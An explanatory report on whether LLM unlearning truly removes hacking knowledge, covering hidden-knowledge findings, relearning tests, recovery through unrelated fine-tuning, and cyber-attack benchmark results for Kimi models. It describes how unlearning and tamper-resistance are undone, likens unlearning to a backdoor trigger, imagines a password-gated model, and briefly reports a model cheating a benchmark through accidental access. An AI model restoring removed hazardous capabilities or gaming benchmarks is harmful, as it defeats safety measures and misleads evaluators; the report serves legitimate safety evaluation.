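A model with no knowledge of hacking would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time, and perhaps more often on these questions. The original model may have got some of them right only because the correct option was worded more plausibly, and unlearning wouldn't remove that clue. The ideal comparison is a similar model that was never trained on hacking text. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to raise the figure from a quarter to more than half in so many models.

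*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found that some unlearned models scored low on biology questions because of their answer format. When a model's output contained no readable choice, the researchers gave it the score expected from random guessing. A model that had only stopped answering in the expected format would therefore score the same as one that had lost the knowledge and was guessing.

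The other nine models may still contain cybersecurity knowledge. Models unlearned with two of the study's methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the correct answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations in the same direction whenever they processed a cybersecurity question. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account on a Chinese news site, reports that when Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. If the 14 were counted on the same measure, they would not include the K-FADE and CUT models, which scored below half. The count of 14 would then be a minimum, because at least some of the models that passed the answer-text test also contained hidden knowledge.

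### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap also traced how the methods lower the score, by comparing individual neurons before and after unlearning. A neuron in these models does something simple. It computes one number, its activation a, and adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by that number, to the token's vector:

new h = h + a·v

Unlearning can leave v alone and still change the model drastically by making a much larger.

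In the first mechanism, certain neurons that respond to cybersecurity fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning, but stay weak on other text. Suppose a token's vector is (2, 1) and a neuron used to add (0.1, −0.1) to it. At 50 times the strength, the neuron adds (5, −5), giving (7, −4), which bears little resemblance to the original. Later layers then work from noise. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text. The methods with the best results on the usual test work this way.

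Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and TAR (a method designed to resist later fine-tuning) all work in a different way. In models trained with them, the middle layers seem to compute the correct answer, and the last layers then suppress it. According to 凤凰网, neurons that were already active on all text become 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with TAR. The damage therefore reaches ordinary text too, which fits Lang and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent and NPO destroyed Llama-3-8B's fluency.

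The researchers then reset a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons in an unlearned model to their original state. In several of the models, some of the lost answers ranked first again, whereas resetting random neurons had almost no effect.

Those few dozen neurons probably control whether the model can use knowledge stored elsewhere in it. They are unlikely to have stored the answers themselves, so resetting them probably didn't put the knowledge back. The companion study tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them, removing a single fact required disabling between 44 and 273 neurons. If one fact takes that many, a few dozen neurons can hardly store answers to a wide range of hacking questions.

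The companion study also suggests what real loss looks like. When the researchers disabled the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. It had lost the specific fact and gave an answer that fitted the remaining clues. By contrast, in most of the models whose hacking knowledge was targeted for unlearning, the preferred answer to most questions hadn't changed.

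Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly removed information might do badly on today's tests, Infobae reports. They argue in the study that a forget set can't contain every fact that WMDP-Cyber covers, so a method that erased only the facts in that set would leave many others in place, and the model would keep a fairly high score. To bring the score down to chance, a method has to affect facts it never trained on, and the easiest way to do that is to recognise the subject and disrupt everything about it. If Shone and Dunlap are right, researchers who choose methods by WMDP-Cyber accuracy have been selecting methods that hide knowledge instead of removing it.

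*Watch the Weights* (2025) gives some independent support to the idea of a trigger. Its method looks only at how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, and uses the main changes to spot unusual inputs. On unlearned models, it detected a median of 91.0% of the questions about the unlearned content, with few false alarms. So unlearning leaves the model with something like a detector for the forbidden subject. Merely losing facts wouldn't require a model to recognise questions about them, so this is some evidence that the knowledge is still there, though not proof.

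Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can fully forget hacking knowledge that the forget set didn't include, and they suggest separating such knowledge during training. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows part of the difficulty. It fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". Deleting the neuron would damage an answer about the Bible as well as one about hacking.

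The study covers public research models and none of Anthropic's commercial ones, and its count of 14 depends on which models people had published. It doesn't prove that full removal is impossible, as the business magazine Inc. Russia cautions in its report. More importantly, Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of these models could help with an attack. Ranking a correct answer above three wrong ones only requires recognizing it. An attacker usually has no list of options, and a model that ranks the right answer first may still be unable to produce it or use it in a working exploit.

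### Training on some facts and testing on others

A relearning test briefly trains an unlearned model and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Li and colleagues ran a simple version by fine-tuning on the forget set, but that training may have taught the model the material again. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, makes this criticism more general, showing that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model and so may make an unlearning method look worse than it is.

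To use relearning speed to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, an evaluator needs to know how long a model that never had the knowledge would take to learn it. Without that baseline, the evaluator can't say whether regaining accuracy after 100 training steps is fast or slow.

Deeb and Roger avoid both difficulties by separating the facts they train on from the facts they test:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone work out the others.
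2. They apply unlearning to all of them.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

The test works only if the facts used for training are independent of the facts used for testing. For example, the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one. If training on the first makes the model answer correctly about the second, the training can't have taught it that answer. The answer must already have been in the weights, and training only restored the model's readiness to use it. But if a training fact says that a program has a flaw in its login page, and a test question asks which part of the program is vulnerable, the model could answer from its new training. The result then wouldn't show what survived unlearning.

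The researchers used four collections of 785 facts each. The first contained the years of major twentieth-century events. The second came from MMLU, divided so that training and test questions covered different subjects. The third was WMDP, filtered to remove questions that shared information or tested skills. The fourth contained birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one wording.

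They tried RMU, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The first two lowered accuracy substantially. After retraining, though, accuracy on the test facts returned nearly to its original level. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, where

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

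In 2024 this was strong evidence that the common methods hid most of what they were supposed to remove. But the 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining, so that the unlearned model scores 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model is 27.8 points above chance and the original is 35 points above, which gives a corrected recovery rate of 79%. Without the correction, even a model with no knowledge left would have a recovery rate of 42%. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points.

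Deeb and Roger retrained with several settings and reported the best result, which raises the figures slightly. To check how much, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, and its best accuracy on the test facts was 31.2%. Choosing the best of several runs can apparently add a few points to a score of 25%, far less than the recovery they saw with real knowledge.

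They also tested a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. They taught it the invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers. Then they trained it to conceal some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. This reduced accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, which is good evidence that the test finds hidden knowledge when it exists.

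Stronger unlearning made little difference. When RMU was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on other subjects to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed, since RMU severely damaged those abilities without removing most of the facts.

On the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates under 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is shallower and easier to reverse. An evaluator who tests unlearning on facts about invented people, as Gupta and colleagues did, may therefore overestimate how robustly a method would remove hacking knowledge learned in pretraining.

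### Facts, skills and the hole that training fills

The filtered WMDP questions left out skills because skills could not be kept independent of one another. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their design doesn't cover skills such as coding. If someone retrains a model on half of a programmer's skills, the other half will improve too, whether or not the model had those skills before. This is a serious gap for hacking. The test works best for isolated facts, such as which tool uses which command, and worst for the ability to find a flaw in unfamiliar code.

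In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that the gap between knowledge and skills is smaller than it seems, because skills also rest on information. A model that lost Python's syntax, for example, could no longer write Python. One reader replied that research on the inner workings of models suggests memorised facts and learned skills use different kinds of circuits, so unlearning may affect them differently. Both points can be true. Removing a field's names and conventions would probably slow a model down, but a model that reasons well can work some of them out again and read others in its prompt. Roger accepts this limit and adds that removing information can't help when an attack needs only permitted knowledge, for instance if a developer wants a model to help students with hacking competitions.

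Another reader raised a deeper objection to relearning tests. Suppose someone could cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model. The model's remaining knowledge would still fit a story about a young wizard, which might help it relearn the missing facts quickly after a little training on the books. An evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the facts had been there all along.

Roger answers that an attacker could use the gap too. If a small amount of training turns the gap back into knowledge, the developer has little reason to trust that the model is safe. This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to publish the weights, but less so on the question of what the model contains. Using truly independent facts reduces that problem, since nothing in the shape of the gap should reveal a particular date.

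### Recovery after training on something unrelated

The August 2026 study avoided teaching the answers even more simply. It fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems, which contain no biology, and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know. The two ILU methods are variants of RMU and NPO.

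| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |

RMU did worst. The model scored 48.2 points above chance before unlearning and 44.5 points above chance after the maths training, which is 92% of the original margin. Its general ability fell slightly during that training, so general improvement can't explain the gain. If a developer publishes an RMU-treated model, users may accidentally restore hazardous knowledge while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

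GradDiff's result is less informative because that model was so badly damaged that it scored at about chance level on MMLU as well, and the maths training brought both scores back up. With IDK-AP, accuracy rose by only 5.2 points. IDK-AP may have removed more of the knowledge, or maths problems may have been the wrong kind of training to bring it back. The model's low MMLU score also leaves open the possibility that it was simply worse at everything.

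These results are for biology questions, which depend more on facts than the hacking questions do. They show that RMU's effect can be fragile, but the amount of hacking knowledge recovered could be quite different.

### Whether the recovered answers are genuine

Unlearned models sometimes choose the correct letter on a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer, which can make removed knowledge look hidden. An intervention that shifts a model's preferences among the letters can also raise its score without restoring any knowledge. The NPO models in the August 2026 study wrote incoherent text regardless of the question, so their higher scores are weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

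*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked at what the two RMU versions wrote after the direction that hid their knowledge was deleted. It sorted their explanations of correct answers by whether the reasoning supported the choice. The correct answers were either "recovered", meaning wrong before the deletion and right afterwards, or right throughout.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text gives no support | Contradictory or incoherent |
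|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, so multiple-choice accuracy overstates recovery. But even when these models had never lost the answer, their reasoning supported it only 60% to 63% of the time, while the original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. Much of the poor reasoning therefore comes from general damage to the unlearned model and doesn't show that a recovered answer was a fluke. With RMU, recovered answers were about 63% as likely to look genuine as answers that were right throughout, and with ILU-RMU they were about 78% as likely.

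The samples were small. All the percentages fit groups of 30 answers, and if each group had 30, the difference between 40% and 63% is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The smaller difference between 47% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

Deleting the direction restored about 26 points of the RMU model's accuracy. Under the strict count, 40% of that gain remains, or about ten points, which still needs explaining. An evaluator who wants to claim that hidden knowledge survived should report both the gain in accuracy and the share of it that holds up when someone reads the explanations. The grader who reads them shouldn't know which answers were recovered, because it is easy to find sense in a vague answer when one expects to.

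### Unlearning that is meant to withstand retraining

Much of this evidence is less relevant to closed models, and Li and colleagues can fairly reply that they designed RMU for those. Providers can apply it after any customer fine-tuning, so a relearning test measures resistance to something that customers can't do. Hidden knowledge could still be harmful in a closed model, because a hand-written jailbreak needs no access to the weights and can bring out knowledge that was hidden but not removed.

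The reply doesn't apply to open-weight models, and researchers have tried to build methods that survive retraining. One, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers. After trying a wide range of training settings, they got the same accuracy from it as from fine-tuning the original model. TAR's developers report that it is vulnerable to LoRA and similar forms of fine-tuning. This may be because TAR suppresses hacking answers in the last layers, as Shone and Dunlap found, so the answers are already in the model and training only has to stop the suppression.

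These failures also show that an evaluator learns very little from retraining a model once, with one set of settings, and seeing no recovery. The developer of a resistant method may have trained the model against exactly those settings.

One commenter on Roger's essay imagines a model that hides hazardous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, and that also resists all fine-tuning. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but a relearning test would not detect it. A good result on a relearning test can therefore mean either that the knowledge was removed or that the model resists training. The commenter thinks lasting resistance is hopeless against an attacker with the weights and decent resources. If so, the test remains useful, because attackers and evaluators will keep finding ways past the resistance.

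Another approach is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* discusses a past experiment in which the teacher was an ideal model that had never seen the forget set. The researchers trained two students to imitate it. One started from the weights of a model that had learned everything, including the material to be forgotten, and the other started from random weights.

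Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the teacher, so no test based on answers would have shown that one knew more than the other. Then the researchers trained all three models on the missing material. The student that started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher. The student that had once known it relearned it much faster. Its weights still encoded that knowledge, even though it had learned to behave like a model without it.

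This experiment supplies a baseline that most relearning tests lack, because the ideal teacher shows how fast a model learns something for the first time. It also suggests a method in which a developer unlearns a topic in the usual way, however superficially, and then trains a fresh student to imitate the result. The student learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs has no obvious way to reach it. However, the student has to learn everything else from scratch, which gives up much of the efficiency that made unlearning attractive.

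The essay's author, who worked on the experiment, now draws a bleaker conclusion from it, suspecting that no efficient method can make a finished model forget robustly. The author suspects that the only ways to succeed are to keep the model from learning the material or to damage it so much that the relevant structure is gone. Damage doesn't guarantee removal, since a model can lose much of its general ability and keep the knowledge, as happened with RMU at its highest strength. GRAM, which uses removable modules, belongs with the methods that prevent learning, and AE Studio (2026) says that the knowledge stayed removed when simulated attackers tried to train it back in.

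## Testing what the model can do in hacking tasks

Relearning tests and answer rankings show whether knowledge survives in a model's weights, but someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know whether it can break into computer systems. Hacking tasks measure this directly. An evaluator puts the model in a sealed environment, gives it a target to attack, and checks whether the attack works.

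### Why answers and attacks can disagree

A model can know every fact that an attack requires and still fail to carry it out. Writing an exploit takes skills that answering multiple-choice questions does not. According to *ExploitGym*, which introduces a large set of exploitation tasks, a model must reason in detail about how a program uses memory, adjust to what happens while the program runs, and keep making progress over a long stretch of work.

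Small errors also accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete 0.95³² ≈ 19% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete only 3%. Unlearning that made a model slightly less reliable at every step could therefore stop most attacks while barely changing its score on questions.

Unlike a multiple-choice test, a hacking task can give the model error messages and let it retry failed steps, which makes it more likely to complete the attack. If the model notices when a step has failed and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes the attack 72% of the time.

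A model can also fail the questions but still succeed at the attack. If unlearning has made it forget a password-cracking tool's options, it may miss every WMDP-Cyber question about that tool, but in a terminal it can read the options in the tool's built-in help. If it has forgotten that the tool exists, it may find the tool through a web search. A model that has lost the name for a type of memory error may still have the programming skill to read a function and see that it copies more data than the available space can hold.

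In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published scores that show that general knowledge and hacking ability are only loosely connected. The models are now old. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the other two tests consist of hacking tasks.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8% | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2% | 66.7% | 46.9% |
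| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| gpt-oss | 85.5% | 42.2% | 49.5% |

GPT-5 scored only 2.3 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on MMLU-Pro, but its solve rate on Cybench was more than four times as high. gpt-oss had the lowest MMLU-Pro score but came second on Cybench. MMLU-Pro isn't a test of hacking knowledge, so this is only suggestive, but Meta found a similar mismatch between WMDP-Cyber and Cybench. The hacking tests also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on CVE-Bench but 27 points behind it on Cybench.

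### How a task test works

Hacking tasks take a lot of work to build. Each one in CVE-Bench, for example, takes 5 to 24 hours. The targets come from the US government's catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that someone has to rebuild each vulnerable application inside containers, which are isolated packages of software that behave like separate machines. Some containers run the application, its database and its supporting services, and another holds a reference exploit. Some attacks need a victim, such as when the attacker plants a script in a website that other people trust, so the environment also simulates a person visiting the page.

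The model usually works through a command line. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. The evaluator limits how many attempts and tokens the model may use. At the end, a program checks the result, so no grader has to judge whether an explanation of an attack would work. In a hacking competition, for instance, the model typically has to submit a secret string that it can read only after breaking in.

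These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. In Meta's Cybench test, gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each, whereas CAISI reported 49.5% for gpt-oss. If both tested the same version, the difference must come from the set-up. An evaluator who used different set-ups before and after unlearning could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of unlearning.

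The tests also start at different points in an attack:

| Test | Starting point | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A task from a hacking competition | Solve the task |
| CVE-Bench | An application with a known flaw | Attack it successfully |
| ExploitGym | An input that triggers a known flaw | Turn it into a working exploit |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in a browser engine | Run code of the attacker's choice, with credit for progress |
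| The Last Ones | Initial access to a simulated company network | Complete a 32-step attack and steal data |

ExploitGym is the largest of these tests, with 898 tasks based on real flaws. Its tasks and ExploitBench's begin after someone has found the flaw, so a model that had lost only the ability to find flaws might score as well on them as before. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has a way into the network. An evaluator who uses only one of these tests can leave a whole part of an attack untested.

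Testing an unlearned model on published flaws can be misleading, because the model may have read an account of the flaw, or even the exploit itself, during training. If it fails after unlearning, it may have lost only that account and kept the skill of writing exploits. Flaws found after the model's training ended are a better test of skill, because the model can't remember them.

### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

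Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed its hacking ability using ExploitBench and The Last Ones.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 since-patched flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Crashing a program shows that a flaw is reachable, but, as Anthropic points out, it doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw to do harm. ExploitBench therefore divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. The model first has to reach the faulty code and reproduce the crash. At higher levels, it has to read and write memory at will, and then control which instructions V8 runs. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

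The table combines the agencies' results with the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
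| Step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never ran its own code on the target, so its whole score of 32% came from partial progress. The security company Irregular found something similar on its hardest set of tasks, where K3 showed relevant skill at researching vulnerabilities but never turned it into a confirmed break-in (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

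The network test is less reassuring. The Last Ones has about 20 machines across four sections of a network, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. According to TechInformed, the route begins with reconnaissance and an attack on a website. The model then steals login details, moves between machines, reverse-engineers a program, compromises the system the company uses to build and distribute its software, and finally copies data out.

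K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. If the average of 17 covers the same ten attempts, the other nine averaged about 15 steps. That is less than half the work, because later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The best closed models tested by then had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. The simulated network was built with a route through it, had no defenders, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, K3 could sometimes take over a whole network although it couldn't finish a single browser exploit. Unlearning that removed only the ability to write new exploits would leave much of this danger.

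The agencies called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models could do rather than what customers would get from them.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as a White House adviser had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain plenty of programming and very little exploitation. If this were the main reason, keeping exploit material out of training would be a powerful safeguard even for a model that programs well, but Moonshot's next model casts doubt on that.

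### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 9.5-point fall

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and published its weights in early November. The model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 but has had much more training, during which it got better at finding vulnerabilities. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a report on the Russian-language news site kv.by, says Moonshot traced this improvement to cybersecurity material in the training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

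For the public version, Moonshot removed this material from both places but kept the general programming material. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the text came from the mid-training data, used in a phase between pretraining and the final tuning. Moonshot's approach is data filtering, not unlearning, because the public version never trained on the removed material.

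Moonshot compared the public version with a similar one trained without these measures. Its internal test, xdev-bench-hard, requires a model to find and exploit recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and in Node.js and JavaScriptCore, which both run JavaScript. The GLM-5.3 score in the table comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese report by IT之家 on the release of the weights.

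| Model | Score | As a fraction of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the measures | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks, and the 9.5-point drop is probably a difference of two tasks. A second run might easily have given a difference of one task or four. A drop is plausible, since a model with less practice at hacking should be somewhat worse at it, but its size is very uncertain.

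The comparison is still valuable because Moonshot trained two similar models, one with the material and one without, and had both attack real software. Taken at face value, the results mean that the public version succeeded about 90% as often as the other.

K3 solved the equivalent of 7 tasks. Its successor, which had extra training, solved 17 without the cybersecurity material and 19 with it. Ten of the twelve additional tasks therefore came from training that Moonshot regarded as unrelated to security. Over the same period, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general command-line work, rose from 13% to 65.7%. K3 may have struggled with exploits less because it lacked exploit examples than because it couldn't complete long technical tasks of any kind.

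K3.1 Pro was built on K3, and Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so the new model kept whatever security knowledge K3 had. Some useful material may also have got past the filter. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn hacking from ordinary programming alone, but it suggests that a model with some security knowledge can become much better at exploitation by becoming more persistent and better at programming. That is also a problem for unlearning if a developer removes hacking knowledge and then keeps improving the model's general skills.

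The test may also understate what the filtering achieved. A model that solves 19 of 21 tasks probably finds many of them easy, and it could lose some ability and still solve those. ExploitGym would be more sensitive, because the public version scored only 20.7% on it, according to IT之家. An ExploitGym score for the unfiltered version would show whether the two versions differ more on harder tasks.

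Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It arguably met that standard, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the public one finished just behind it. But the standard allows the danger to grow as long as another company's model is ahead. The public K3.1 Pro is far more capable than K3, which the two agencies already considered able to attack weakly defended networks. Its ExploitBench score in IT之家's table is 74.7%, close to the average of the leading US models in July, although differences in set-up make the two figures hard to compare. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still find security flaws, as ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports.

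### Why unlearning experiments rarely include hacking tasks

Moonshot could measure a loss because its model solved most of the tasks to begin with. Most unlearning experiments use models that would solve few or none of them. Li and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Easley and Farquhar, and Ronchetti did most of their work on hacking knowledge with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and judged them by their answers to questions and requests. Even K3, which is hundreds of times larger, failed to run its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores zero before unlearning will also score zero afterwards, so its score can't show how much knowledge the method removed.

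Small models have been improving, so size alone doesn't determine what a model can do. But moving to a model that can reliably carry out attacks is expensive. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and unlearning requires more memory than running the model. The budget also has to cover the attacks, each of which can use millions of tokens.

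An easier way to avoid a score of zero is to give credit for partial progress, as ExploitBench does. A model that used to gain control of memory and now only reproduces crashes has lost an important ability, even if it never completed an exploit. Guided tasks like Meta's also capture partial progress, because a model can continue after failing a step.

A medium-sized model may be the best compromise. For example, gpt-oss-120b solves enough Cybench tasks that unlearning could lower its score, and it is much smaller than K3. The evaluator could drop tasks that the model always or never solves. But choosing tasks because the model solved them once would favour lucky successes, and its score would probably fall on a second run even without unlearning. The evaluator should therefore retest the original model on the chosen tasks and use the new score as the baseline.

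### A comparison that would answer the question

The most useful experiment would test one model before and after unlearning, with the same scaffold, tools, number of attempts and token limit. It would run every task with and without web search, and score each stage of an attack separately. Here is an invented set of results:

| Stage | Before, no search | Before, with search | After, no search | After, with search |
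|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 70% | 75% | 35% | 72% |
| Writing an exploit | 50% | 55% | 20% | 24% |
| Moving through a network | 60% | 62% | 58% | 61% |

Unlearning halved the success rate at reconnaissance, but search reversed nearly all of the drop. The model had lost facts that anyone can look up, so the unlearning would hardly hinder an attacker with an internet connection. In writing exploits, search recovered only four percentage points, which suggests that the model had lost something a web page can't easily replace. Its ability to move through a network barely changed. Averaging the success rates of all the stages without search would show a drop from 60% to 38% and hide these differences.

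In the condition with search, looking up a published flaw may return a complete exploit, and the test would then measure whether the model can copy it. Evaluators can avoid this and keep the environment sealed by having the model search a fixed offline collection of web pages, with anything about the particular targets removed. They also have to make sure that the model cannot reach the internet in the condition without search. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* warns that published scores may partly reflect such accidental access. Real attackers have the manuals installed on the machine, so it makes sense to leave these in place and report that they were there.

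Each stage should start from a saved copy of the environment in which the earlier stages have already succeeded. In The Last Ones, most steps depend on the ones before, so a model that fails at step 3 never gets to try step 20. If unlearning damaged only reconnaissance, a single run from start to finish would make every later skill look damaged too.

A model's success rate can fall for reasons other than lost ability. Methods such as RMU disrupt a model whenever it processes text about hacking, which fills both the instructions and the tool output in a hacking task. The model might write gibberish after its first command and fail every task, although the skill is still in its weights. An evaluator could detect this by reading the records of failed attempts, and could also see whether the model refused, gave up early or tried a sensible approach that didn't work. If the model is open-weight,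 the evaluator should also fine-tune the unlearned version briefly and run the tasks again. In the August 2026 biology study, training on school maths restored most of what RMU had suppressed, and an attacker would have good reason to try training better suited to hacking.

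## Measuring what defenders lose

Unlearning that makes a model fail every hacking task may still be a bad result if the model can no longer help defenders. Developers usually check for this damage with general exams, which can miss almost all of it.

### How an overall score hides the loss

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its score on the computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%. Only 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are about computer security, so losing 20 of those answers lowers the overall score by about 0.14 points. Even if Zephyr-7B had got all 100 wrong, that would have lowered its overall score by less than half a point.

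Counting only points above chance, Zephyr-7B kept 97% of its overall score after unlearning but only 50% of its computer security score. Yi-34B kept 36% of its computer security score, and Mixtral-8x7B kept 60%.

A test of 100 questions is also imprecise. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points if their errors are independent. Zephyr-7B's 20-point drop is too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain a ten-point drop. A developer who reports "no significant loss" on such a test may have used too few questions to detect one.

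Another check by Li and colleagues has a similar weakness. They found that RMU left Yi-34B's activations on ordinary computing text close to the original ones. That text was their unused retain set about computing, which they had gathered without searching for security, so the check could not have revealed the damage behind Yi-34B's 38-point drop on the security questions.

### What each measure can detect

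Most unlearning experiments use some combination of four measures of what the model keeps. Lang and colleagues used about 2,000 computer science questions from CS-Bench alongside their hacking test.

| Measure | Damage it can detect | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, overall | Broad loss of knowledge | Loss in one subject, or an inability to write |
| MMLU, computer security | Loss of introductory security knowledge | Small losses, or an inability to do practical work |
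| CS-Bench questions | Damage to neighbouring subjects, such as data structures | Loss of security knowledge or programming skill |
| MT-Bench, conversations graded by GPT-4 | Gibberish and failure to follow instructions | Loss of any specialist knowledge |

Lang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show why one measure can't replace another:

| Method | CS-Bench questions | MMLU | MT-Bench fluency |
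|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.19% | 62.19% | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.00% | 28.56% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 30.17% | 59.84% | 3.97 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on changed predictions | 52.13% | 55.70% | 1.01 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 55.27% | 59.96% | 5.18 |
| RMU | 56.55% | 61.13% | 5.39 |

Plain gradient ascent scored badly on everything. Its 16.00% on computer science is below chance, as is its score on hacking questions, and probably reflects broken output more than lost knowledge.

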